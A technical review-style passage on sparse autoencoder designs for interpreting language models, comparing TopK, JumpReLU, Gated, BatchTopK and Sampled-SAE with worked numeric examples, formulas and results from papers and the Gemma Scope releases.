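A user who suspects that a latent has been displaced might raise k. Makhzani and Frey found that doing so slightly improved classification. Their best result on digits came from training with k = 25 and then keeping the 75 largest pre-activations.

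Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with one value of k and tested them with others. When they used fewer latents than in training, the strongest ones still gave a reasonable reconstruction, which improved as more were added back. Reconstruction error kept falling for values slightly above the training k, then rose substantially. The damage to the language model's predictions was milder. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to k.

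A short calculation shows how extra latents can do harm. Adding a latent with activation f and a decoder direction v of length 1 changes the squared error by

$$f^2 - 2f\,(r \cdot v)$$

This lowers the error only if r · v is more than f/2, meaning that the missing part contains more than half as much of the latent's direction as the latent adds. During training, a latent ranked just below the top k adds nothing on that input, so it gets no gradient there toward meeting this condition. Its pre-activation also reflects the whole input, including parts that the top k already reconstruct. In the example with readings of 10 and 3, latent 1 leaves nothing missing, so everything latent 2 adds is error.

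To fix this, Gao and colleagues used Multi-TopK, which trains with more than one k at once. They added one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k. If k is 32, each training step also reconstructs the input with 128 latents, so the latents ranked 33rd to 128th receive gradients too. Reconstruction then kept improving as k increased across the whole range tested, though it was slightly worse at the original k.

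A single fixed threshold can replace TopK after training, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. For ordinary TopK autoencoders, the threshold reconstructed inputs as well as TopK only when the average number of active latents stayed below the training k, and did worse above that. After Multi-TopK training, the two performed almost equally whatever the average number of active latents.

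### How the learned features compare with those of other designs

TopK latents seem to fire on fewer irrelevant tokens than ReLU latents do. Gao and colleagues used an automated method to describe each latent by short token patterns from text on which it fires, then tested those patterns on other text. At a similar L0, the share of activations that the patterns predicted was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. The share of predicted activations that occurred was slightly lower for TopK, at just over 0.9 times the ReLU figure. The method can express only simple patterns, so it provides little evidence about latents that respond to more abstract content.

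The researchers also tested whether single latents could be used to predict the answers to 61 yes-or-no questions about text, such as its sentiment or language. The best TopK latents generally did better than the best ReLU latents. The test used pre-activations, so a TopK latent could score well even if other latents often kept it out of the top k. The result supports the view that TopK learns better encoder directions, but it doesn't show that a TopK latent reliably fires when its concept is present.

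The ranking also changes the shape of the region in which a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, whereas a TopK latent's boundary depends on all the other latents and can have many faces. According to Hindupur and colleagues, this should help TopK with concepts that no single flat boundary can separate. They tested this on two-dimensional clusters, scoring latents by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK scored about equally on both clusters, and not very well on either, so the extra flexibility brought little benefit here.

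*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, including TopK, on eight measures. A Matryoshka design, which trains each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input by itself, scored best on five of the eight, although its reconstruction was slightly worse.

One of those measures concerns absorption, in which a specific latent represents a general feature in place of the general latent. Since every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can include the mammal direction in its "pig" latent and leave the "mammal" latent off whenever a pig appears. Absorption occurs under other sparsity rules as well, but with TopK it frees one of the k places for another latent. It also produces another misleading zero, since the "mammal" latent is inactive on a text about a mammal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions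 that the evidence for Matryoshka's advantage on absorption comes from a narrow task, recognising the first letter of a word.

Choosing latents more carefully doesn't necessarily produce better features. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time over k steps, subtracting each one's contribution from the input before choosing the next. In the example with readings of 10 and 3, it would subtract latent 1's contribution, leaving nothing for latent 2. On synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this improved reconstruction without recovering the true features, because the procedure exploited accidental overlaps between directions. They compared it with BatchTopK rather than plain TopK, but BatchTopK and TopK both choose latents in a single pass, which may protect them from this kind of overfitting.

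TopK is no longer the default choice for new autoencoders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for a large set of autoencoders trained on Qwen3 models, citing earlier evidence that it gives a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

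## JumpReLU: a threshold learned for each latent

A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent its own threshold and keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds that threshold. Unlike under TopK, whether a latent is active therefore doesn't depend on how its pre-activation ranks against the others. The JumpReLU function dates from at least 2015. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, showed how to train the thresholds in autoencoders for language models.

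For latent i with pre-activation zᵢ and threshold θᵢ, which is always positive, the activation is

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With made-up thresholds of 5, 2.8, 1.5 and 0.9, the inputs from the first section become:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
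| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Input A has four active latents, B has two and C has one. Latent 3 fires on B with a pre-activation of 2. Latent 2 stays off on C even though its pre-activation is higher, at 2.5, because it also has a higher threshold.

To remove weak false readings, a ReLU also has to lower the correct ones. A threshold leaves the correct ones at full size.

The Gated autoencoder already used a learned threshold for each latent. Its gate opens when eᵢ · (x − b) exceeds −cᵢ, and its size estimate is sᵢ eᵢ · (x − b) + hᵢ. The gate therefore opens exactly when the size estimate exceeds the threshold hᵢ − sᵢcᵢ. The Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders compute the same kind of function but learn it from different losses.

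### The L0 penalty for a single latent

The JumpReLU autoencoder's penalty is the number of active latents itself:

$$S(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f_i > 0]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. For a single true feature of strength a and a latent with the right decoder direction, training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda \, \mathbf{1}[f > 0], \qquad f \ge 0$$

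If the latent stays off, the loss is a². If it fires, the penalty is λ whatever the size of the activation, so the loss is lowest when the activation equals a, and that loss is λ. The latent should therefore fire when a² > λ. With λ = 4, it should fire for a feature of strength 10, because firing reduces the loss from 100 to 4, but stay off for a feature of strength 1.5, because firing would raise the loss from 2.25 to 4.

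| True strength | Activation with L1, λ = 4 | Activation with L0, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 98 | 100 |

The L1 cut-off is λ/2 and the L0 cut-off is √λ. Both equal 2 here because λ is 4, but with λ = 16 they would be 8 and 4.

Shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to match doesn't lower the L0 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still fixed every decoder vector at length 1, but later found that the constraint didn't affect the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

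### Why the threshold has no useful gradient

Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 3 on some input. Raising the threshold to 2.1 changes neither the activation nor the penalty, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero, and gradient descent can't adjust it. The loss stays constant until the threshold reaches 3, where the latent switches off and the loss jumps.

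The L0 penalty gives the encoder and decoder no gradient either, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues accept. As with TopK, only the reconstruction loss trains those parameters. The thresholds alone control sparsity.

The way around the problem is to consider the average loss over all inputs, which does change smoothly. Some inputs have pre-activations between 2 and 2.1, and raising the threshold to 2.1 switches the latent off on exactly those inputs. Each of them saves λ in penalty but may be reconstructed less accurately. Let r′ be the part of an input that the other latents fail to reconstruct. Switching off a latent whose activation is θ raises the squared error by 2θ v · r′ − θ², which gives the slope of the average loss:

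$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i(\theta_i)\left(\mathbb{E}\left[2\theta_i \, v_i \cdot r' - \theta_i^2 \;\middle|\; z_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right)$$

Here 𝔼 is an average, and the one inside the brackets covers only inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. The factor pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how common such inputs are.

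In the single-latent example, the missing part r′ at the threshold is the feature at strength θ, so the expression in the large brackets reduces to θ² − λ. Gradient descent raises the threshold when this is negative (θ² below λ) and lowers it when this is positive (θ² above λ). With λ = 4, the threshold settles at 2, as before.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

Training can't average over all possible inputs, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope with a straight-through estimator. The autoencoder computes its activations with the real threshold, but the gradient calculation uses substitute derivatives, marked here with a tilde:

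$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial \theta} \mathbf{1}[z > \theta] = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial \theta} \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon} K\!\left(\frac{z - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

K is the kernel, a function that weights pre-activations near the threshold, and ε is the bandwidth, which sets how near they must be. The researchers used a rectangular kernel, which is 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so only pre-activations within ε/2 of the threshold count. Smoother kernels gave similar results.

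With these substitutes, the average gradient over a batch of n inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n\varepsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(2\theta_i \, v_i \cdot (x_j - \hat{x}_j) - \lambda\right) K\!\left(\frac{z_i(x_j) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

This is a kernel density estimate of the slope above. Such an estimate measures how common a value is by counting the samples in a small window around it. The θ² term does not appear explicitly, but averaging over inputs just above and just below the threshold recovers it, because the reconstruction x̂ⱼ includes the latent only on the inputs above.

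Suppose a batch has ten inputs, each containing only this latent's feature, with λ = 4, a threshold of 1.5 and a bandwidth of 1. Only two pre-activations, 1.2 and 1.8, fall in the window from 1 to 2. The latent is off on the first input, so the missing part has length 1.2 and the term in the sum is 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 − 4 = −0.4. The latent fires on the second, so nothing is missing and the term is −4. The estimated slope is −4.4/10 = −0.44, so gradient descent raises the threshold. The other eight inputs add nothing to the sum, even if the latent fires strongly on some of them.

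All the designs average gradients over a batch. For most parameters, each input contributes its own gradient, but the true gradient for a threshold is zero on almost any single input. The loss has a slope with respect to the threshold only when averaged over the distribution of pre-activations across inputs, and the batch serves as a sample of that distribution.

JumpReLU activations for an input don't depend on the other inputs in the batch, even during training, although batches do influence where the thresholds end up. After training, the thresholds are fixed, so the same input always gets the same activations.

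Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found in *Gemma Scope* that a large bandwidth gives steady but biased gradient estimates, which lead to good sparsity but worse reconstruction. A small bandwidth makes the estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the autoencoder never becomes sparse. Both DeepMind papers use a bandwidth of 0.001, after scaling the inputs so that their mean squared length is 1. This window is so narrow that if a latent's pre-activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about four inputs in a batch of 4,096 would fall inside it.

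### Comparison with Gated and TopK autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at three places in each of three layers, using 8 billion tokens and a range of sparsity levels. At equal L0, replacing the model's vectors with JumpReLU reconstructions consistently harmed its predictions less than replacing them with Gated reconstructions. JumpReLU did about as well as TopK on this measure, and often slightly better.

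JumpReLU also took less compute to train because it needs no ranking and no auxiliary loss. Few of its latents died even without resets, while about 40% of latents were dead in the original Gated autoencoders at the middle layer despite regular resets. The Gated design had fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, but these made up less than 0.06% of the latents in every design.

As with Gated autoencoders, better reconstruction didn't make the latents noticeably easier to understand. Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 autoencoders without knowing the design, and gave all three designs similar scores. In an automated test, a language model described each latent from example texts and then predicted its activations on those same texts, which is easier than predicting them on new ones. The average scores differed slightly between designs, but scores varied far more between latents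 of the same design.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement over existing methods. Their published comparison covers one language model, though they mention similar preliminary results on the Pythia models.

### Reaching a chosen L0

Unlike TopK, JumpReLU doesn't let researchers set L0 directly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that JumpReLU's L0 depends on a coefficient in the loss, as with L1 training. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with a range of values for this coefficient, λ, and measured the L0 that each produced.

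The coefficient can also take a long time to have any effect. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from the same project as *Sparse but Wrong*, reports that one researcher trained with DeepMind's method for about 2 billion tokens, and that for the first billion or more, L0 hardly fell and raising the coefficient seemed to do nothing. The researcher never got the method to work on small synthetic problems. The narrow window may be part of the reason, because the penalty adjusts only the thresholds, and a threshold moves only when some pre-activations fall inside the window.

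Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest replacing the penalty with one that has a target:

$$\lambda \left(\frac{L_0(x)}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

L₀(x) is the number of latents that fire on input x. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained this way ended close to their L₀ targets and reconstructed about as well as before.

If training applies the formula to each input separately, as written, its average over inputs is the squared relative gap between mean L0 and the target, plus the variance of L0 across inputs divided by the square of the target. The variance term pushes every input toward the same number of active latents, which works against one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK. Averaging L0 over the batch before comparing it with the target would avoid this.

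### Anthropic's recipe of January 2025

In DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds. In the version Anthropic published in January 2025, the gradient from the straight-through estimator reaches all the autoencoder's parameters. Anthropic also uses a different penalty, the levelling-off one described in the section on L1. This penalty has a slope for latents with weak activations, so the encoder can learn to lower activations that add more to the penalty than they remove from the reconstruction error.

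Anthropic also uses a much wider window around each threshold. Its bandwidth is 2, with inputs scaled to a mean length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For vectors with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.03 on DeepMind's scale, or roughly 30 times DeepMind's bandwidth. The batches are eight times as large, at 32,768 inputs. If pre-activations were equally common throughout the wider window, each threshold update would draw on about 250 times as many examples. The estimates should therefore be much less noisy but more biased.

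Anthropic made other changes to prevent dead latents. It added a very small penalty on every latent that doesn't fire, which gives the latent a gradient, and found this extremely helpful. It also chose the initial encoder biases from a sample of the data, so that every latent fires equally often and about 10,000 fire on each input. It raised the sparsity coefficient steadily from zero over the whole of training, whereas DeepMind raised it to its full value over the first 10,000 steps.

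Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point and had not extensively tested its parts separately. With it, the researcher who had struggled with DeepMind's method found that L0 responded to the coefficient, that training needed far fewer tokens, and that the method worked on synthetic data. There, L0 also tended to settle near the true number of active features over a range of coefficients, though less reliably than with an L1 penalty. These results support the recipe as a whole but don't show which change caused the improvement.

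### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

JumpReLU came into wide use through Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind (2024) released in July 2024. The collection covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

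The published thresholds differ from the ones used in training. During training, Lieberum and colleagues divided each layer's vectors by a constant C to give them a standard size. Afterwards they multiplied the thresholds and biases by C so that users can feed in the model's vectors unchanged, which also makes activations C times as large. The original vectors' lengths can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, so an activation of 5 may be large in one layer and small in another.

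The thresholds are learned from the training text, so they may suit other text less well. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructions harmed the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics and most on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Unsuitable thresholds and a lack of latents for other languages could both contribute, and the test doesn't separate the two. Switching from a base model to its chat version mattered less. On the 9-billion-parameter chat model, autoencoders trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than those trained on the chat model itself.

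Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025, covering all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the trained tools total more than a trillion parameters. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes a squared penalty on deviation from a target L0, similar to the one in *Jumping Ahead*. Users can therefore choose an autoencoder by its target, such as 10, 50 or 150 active latents, instead of by the L0 that a given λ happened to produce. The training also includes a penalty on latents that activate very often and a Matryoshka loss, but keeps the bandwidth of 0.001.

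The collection also includes tools that span several layers of the language model, and the technical paper is less clear about how their thresholds were set. McDougall and colleagues write that the final release contains only JumpReLU autoencoders, but also that they typically train multi-layer models with BatchTopK and then convert them to JumpReLU. A JumpReLU threshold in a published model may therefore come from this conversion rather than from the gradient estimate described here.

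## BatchTopK: a sparsity budget shared across a batch

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch but lets the number vary between inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced it as a small change to TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input. On a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch. JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, but its average is hard to set.

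### The training rule

The encoder first computes a pre-activation for every latent on every input, which gives a table with n rows and m columns. The remaining steps, as described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), are simple. A ReLU removes negative values. The autoencoder then flattens the table into one list of n × m numbers, keeps the n × k largest, and sets the rest to zero. Finally it restores the original shape, so that each surviving value goes back to its own input and latent:

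$$f_i(x_j) = \begin{cases} z_i(x_j) & \text{if } z_i(x_j) \text{ is among the } n \times k \text{ largest in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the made-up inputs A, B and C with k = 2, the budget is six entries. The largest values in the flattened list are 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the next one, 2.5, just misses. Back in the table, this gives:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | L0 |
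|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mean L0 is 2, as with TopK, but one place has moved from input C to input A.

The decoder reconstructs each input from its own activations. The loss is the squared error plus the same auxiliary loss for dead latents that TopK uses. As with TopK, the squared error trains a latent only on inputs where it fires. In this batch, it trains latent 3 on no inputs under TopK, but on input A under BatchTopK. It trains latent 2 on all three inputs under TopK, but only on A and B under BatchTopK.

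Within a batch, the rule acts like a single cut-off for all latents and inputs. In this example, any cut-off between 2.5 and 3 gives the same result. The cut-off changes from batch to batch. If a batch contains only one input, BatchTopK is the same as TopK, and if it contains the whole dataset, one cut-off applies to every input. At inference, a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking.

Ayonrinde independently proposed the same rule under the name Mutual Choice. It caps the number of nonzero entries only in total, not per input.

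### One multiplier for the whole batch

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, describe the difference between the two rules with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for minimising something under a constraint. BatchTopK minimises the squared error while holding the total number of active latents in the batch at nk. A single multiplier λ can express that constraint:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( \sum_{j=1}^{n} L_0(x_j) - nk \right)$$

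Here λ is the minimum reduction in squared error that justifies activating a latent, and it is the same for every input in the batch. TopK constrains each input separately, so each input has its own λ.

The expression has the same form as JumpReLU's L0 penalty. With JumpReLU, the designer chooses λ and then measures the resulting L0, whereas choosing the mean L0 in BatchTopK determines λ.

The example shows why a shared multiplier can help. Suppose the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and each pre-activation equals the true strength of its feature. Leaving out an entry of size z adds z² to the squared error, so an entry is worth keeping if z² is greater than λ. Any λ between 6.25 and 9 gives the BatchTopK selection. The TopK selection would need a λ between 25 and 49 for input A, between 4 and 9 for B, and between 0.64 and 6.25 for C, so no single value can produce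 it. TopK discards the 5 on input A, which adds 25 to the error, and keeps the 2.5 on input C, which reduces the error by only 6.25. The total squared error is 30.93 with TopK and 12.18 with BatchTopK.

Lubana and colleagues simplify their derivation by treating the whole dataset as one batch. In practice each batch has its own multiplier, so how much a latent must reduce the error for an input depends on the other inputs in its batch.

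Lubana and colleagues mainly criticise the assumptions behind all these designs. The training objectives treat tokens as independent and assume that the number of active latents follows the same distribution at every position in a text. In two language models, however, they found that the vectors vary along more dimensions later in a text, so later tokens probably need more latents. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK can provide them because its ranking ignores position, so this part of the criticism applies to it less strongly. But it still encodes each token without using the ones before it. In their tests, BatchTopK activations captured little of the similarity between neighbouring tokens and grouped tokens mainly by wording.

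### Results against TopK and JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each one on one billion tokens of web text in batches of 4,096, with k set to 16, 32 or 64. The GPT-2 autoencoders had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and the Gemma ones had 16,384. With 12,288 latents, each batch has about 50 million pre-activations, and BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of them when k = 32.

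On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed vectors better than TopK and degraded the language model's predictions less. On GPT-2, this was true at almost every width.

The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2, BatchTopK reconstructed better and damaged the model's predictions less at every sparsity level. On Gemma, it reconstructed better at all three values of k, but did less damage to predictions only at k = 16. At k = 32 and k = 64, its errors were smaller in total but apparently fell more on directions that the language model uses.

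The JumpReLU autoencoders in this comparison may also have performed worse than they could have. They used the same narrow bandwidth as Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, but only an eighth as many training tokens.

Such differences in training can matter more than the sparsity rule. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured how much intervening on single latents damaged Gemma 2 2B. On a logarithmic scale, the median damage was 0.51 for one set of JumpReLU autoencoders and 2.06 for another set trained on the same layer with a different recipe. The result of a comparison between TopK and JumpReLU reversed when the researchers used autoencoders with similar recipes.

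Synthetic data avoid some of these problems because the true features are known. On their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, and were also very close on reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on both designs because they are popular and score best on SAEBench, but warns that an autoencoder can do well on standard measures without capturing meaningful structure.

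Ayonrinde also found that, on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, Mutual Choice preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at equal sparsity. Those autoencoders were trained on only about 15 million tokens. They also used an extra loss to keep rarely used latents active, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the shared budget.

None of this shows that BatchTopK latents are easier to understand. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability, but they expected it to be about the same as TopK's because the two designs are so similar.

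### How many latents each input gets

In BatchTopK autoencoders, L0 (the number of active latents) varies widely between inputs. Bussmann and colleagues found that some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. The start-of-text token, a marker placed before each text, produced a separate peak at the low end of the distribution. Its vector is the same every time, so in principle one latent is enough to reconstruct it, but TopK would still activate k latents.

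Ayonrinde saw the same pattern, although Mutual Choice used about 10 latents on this token, which suggests that training doesn't always reach the sparsest solution.

The start-of-text token can explain only a small part of BatchTopK's advantage. Bussmann and colleagues split their text into sequences of up to 128 tokens. If one input in 128 is a start token and uses 1 latent instead of 32, the other inputs can use an average of 32.24 latents, up from 32. Most of the benefit must therefore come from differences between ordinary tokens.

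### Swapping the rules after training

The same researchers tested whether BatchTopK simply selects better from the pre-activations that a TopK autoencoder already produces. They applied BatchTopK to an autoencoder trained with TopK, and TopK to one trained with BatchTopK. Both combinations performed poorly.

Using BatchTopK on an autoencoder trained with TopK did not improve the reconstructions, although it did in the example with perpendicular directions. This indicates that BatchTopK's advantage does not come only from better selection. The encoder and decoder appear to adapt to the rule used in training, so the rule also shapes the dictionary.

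The gradients may explain why. With k = 32, a TopK latent that ranks 50th on some input gets no gradient from the squared error there, and its pre-activation may be only interference. BatchTopK can still select it if its value is large compared with values on other inputs. TopK training doesn't make values comparable across inputs, because it ranks each input separately. Applying TopK to an autoencoder trained with BatchTopK cuts an input that used 80 latents down to 32, and activates 31 extra latents on an input that needed only one.

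The swap test alone can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the encoder and how much from the decoder directions. But decoder directions, too, are trained only on inputs where their latents fire, and those inputs differ under the two rules. The test was also small, using only one set of GPT-2 autoencoders.

Training with a shared budget may also reduce the overfitting to k that Gao and colleagues saw with TopK. Ayonrinde reports that Mutual Choice autoencoders gave usable reconstructions over a wider range of k than TopK autoencoders did, probably because the same token receives more latents in some training batches than in others.

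### The assumption that larger values matter more

BatchTopK is meant to keep the activations that reduce the error most, but it ranks them only by size. This assumes that larger activations matter more, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. TopK makes the same assumption, but only when comparing latents on the same input. BatchTopK extends it to comparisons between different latents on different inputs.

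Ayonrinde's argument for the heuristic depends on decoder directions having length 1. A latent's activation is then exactly the length of what it adds to the reconstruction, so a small activation can change the reconstruction only slightly. If r is the part of the input that is still missing, adding an activation f can lower the squared error by at most

$$2f\lVert r \rVert - f^2$$

If the missing part has length 5, the squared error is 25. An activation of 0.1 can reduce that error by at most 0.99, to 24.01, while an activation of 5 could remove all of it. An activation achieves the largest possible reduction only if its direction matches that of the missing part.

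Overlap between directions can therefore distort the ranking. Suppose latent 2's reading of 3 on input B were only interference from latent 1's feature, while the 2.5 on input C reflected a feature that is present. BatchTopK would still keep the 3 and discard the 2.5.

JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders depend less on the heuristic, because a latent with its own threshold can fire even if its values are naturally small. Ayonrinde acknowledges that some small activations may be important in certain contexts and that they are hard to keep in current designs.

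### Do strong latents crowd out steady ones?

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) object to BatchTopK on these grounds. They argue that its ranking creates an "activation lottery", in which latents that fire rarely but very strongly displace latents that fire steadily at moderate strength. The steady latents may be more informative, even though each of their activations removes less error.

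If input A in the example instead had pre-activations of 9, 8, 7 and 6.5, it would take four of the six places. Input B would then keep only its 4 and lose the 3, even though nothing about B had changed.

One unusual input has much less influence in a batch of thousands of shuffled inputs. With 4,096 inputs and k = 32, an input that activates 500 latents uses only about 0.4% of the budget. A more persistent problem is that a latent whose values always stay below the shared cut-off never fires, no matter how often its feature occurs.

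Oozeer and colleagues propose Sampled-SAE, which limits the latents that can enter the ranking. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Compute all pre-activations and give each latent a score based on its values across the batch.
2. Keep the k × ℓ latents with the highest scores as a candidate pool, where ℓ is a number the designer chooses.
3. Set all other latents to zero and apply BatchTopK to the pool.

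If ℓ is large enough for the pool to contain every latent, the method is ordinary BatchTopK. At the other extreme, when ℓ = 1, the pool has k latents and n inputs, so it contains exactly as many entries as the budget allows. Every positive pre-activation in the pool survives, regardless of its rank.

The researchers tried several scores, including the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of a latent's squared values), the sum of squares, and entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread over the batch. They also tried choosing the pool at random.

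The ℓ2 norm favours steady latents less than the paper claims. A latent that fires at 100 on 5% of inputs has an average squared value of 500, compared with 50 for one that fires at 10 on half of them, so the rare, strong latent scores higher. The paper says the opposite. The sum of squares ranks latents in the same order as the norm, so it has the same problem. Both scores do filter out extremely rare spikes. In a batch of 4,096, a latent with a value of 2 on every input has a sum of squares of 16,384, compared with 10,000 for one that fires once at 100.

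Oozeer and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents and k = 60 on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, using 25 million tokens of text. They then tested how well a simple classifier could detect given concepts from a few selected latents. The ℓ2 norm with ℓ = 5 gave the following results:

| Latents used by the classifier | Accuracy with BatchTopK | Accuracy with Sampled-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.3% |
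| 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 85.6% |

Sampled-SAE was clearly better than BatchTopK when the classifier used one or five latents, about equal with two, and worse with ten. Its FVU was 0.047, nearly twice BatchTopK's 0.025. A random pool with ℓ = 4 also did slightly better than BatchTopK with one latent, at 68.8%, but worse with two, five or ten. Some of the gain with a single latent may therefore come just from the smaller pool.

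Scoring by the norm or the sum of squares also reduced absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) showed that BatchTopK doesn't prevent absorption by itself, using toy data with 12 perpendicular features. One was a general feature present on 40% of inputs, and another was a specific case of it. A BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 2 still merged the two in the way typical of absorption, although its loss had no L1 penalty. A shared budget keeps the incentive to merge them, because leaving the general latent off on one input frees a slot that any other input in the batch can use.

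Oozeer and colleagues also found that Sampled-SAE can have two to three times as many latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They take this as evidence that BatchTopK underuses such latents. But sharing the same budget among fewer latents makes frequent firing more likely anyway. With k = 60 and ℓ = 5, each batch has a pool of 300 latents, so if the budget is fully used, each fires on 20% of the batch's inputs on average.

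Other results favour BatchTopK. It scored highest in an automated interpretability test, though the differences were small, and its latents were more reproducible. Across training runs with different random starting points, the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest counterpart was 0.28 for BatchTopK and at most 0.18 for the Sampled-SAE versions. Oozeer and colleagues report no evidence that Sampled-SAE's denser latents are more interpretable. All these results come from one layer of one small model.

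A test on synthetic data could have answered the question more directly. The researchers generated 1,024 features in 256 dimensions and divided them into four groups by whether each feature was rare (present on 2% of inputs) or frequent (20%), and strong or weak. They planned to count how many features in each group an autoencoder recovered. BatchTopK trained well and explained about 99% of the variance, but Sampled-SAE performed much worse, and they released the paper before fixing the problem or counting the recovered features.

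The BatchTopK result is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The frequent, weak features contribute roughly 3% of the variance in these data, so an autoencoder that explains 99% of the variance must capture most of their contribution. It may still represent those features through mixed latents instead of giving each its own.

### Batch size and composition

BatchTopK compares inputs with each other, so its cut-off depends on how many inputs a batch has and how similar they are. As a rough example, suppose that under a fixed cut-off, L0 averages the target of 32 and varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 20. In shuffled batches of 4,096, mean L0 would then have a standard deviation of about 0.3, or 1% of the target, so BatchTopK would rarely need to move the cut-off much to hit the target exactly. In batches of 16, the standard deviation would be 5, or 16%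 of the target, and the cut-off would have to move much more. Neighbouring tokens from one text tend to resemble each other, so an unshuffled batch behaves like a smaller shuffled one.

Most experimental evidence on batch size is indirect. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) fine-tuned autoencoders with a loss based on the language model's predictions, which made it impossible to shuffle the tokens. Batches of 2 and 32 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, led to only minor differences on SAEBench. This suggests that correlated tokens do little harm to the gradients in fine-tuning. But these were TopK autoencoders, whose activations don't depend on the batch, so the experiment didn't test how correlated tokens affect BatchTopK's selection.

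Batch size can also affect learning when activations are not ranked across inputs. *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) proves this for a single-neuron autoencoder trained on perpendicular data. Training reaches a minimum of the loss at any batch size, but the batch size affects which one. When each step uses the whole dataset, the solution is dense and stays close to the starting direction, so there is little feature learning. A BatchTopK experiment that varied the batch size would have to separate this effect from the effect of the moving cut-off.

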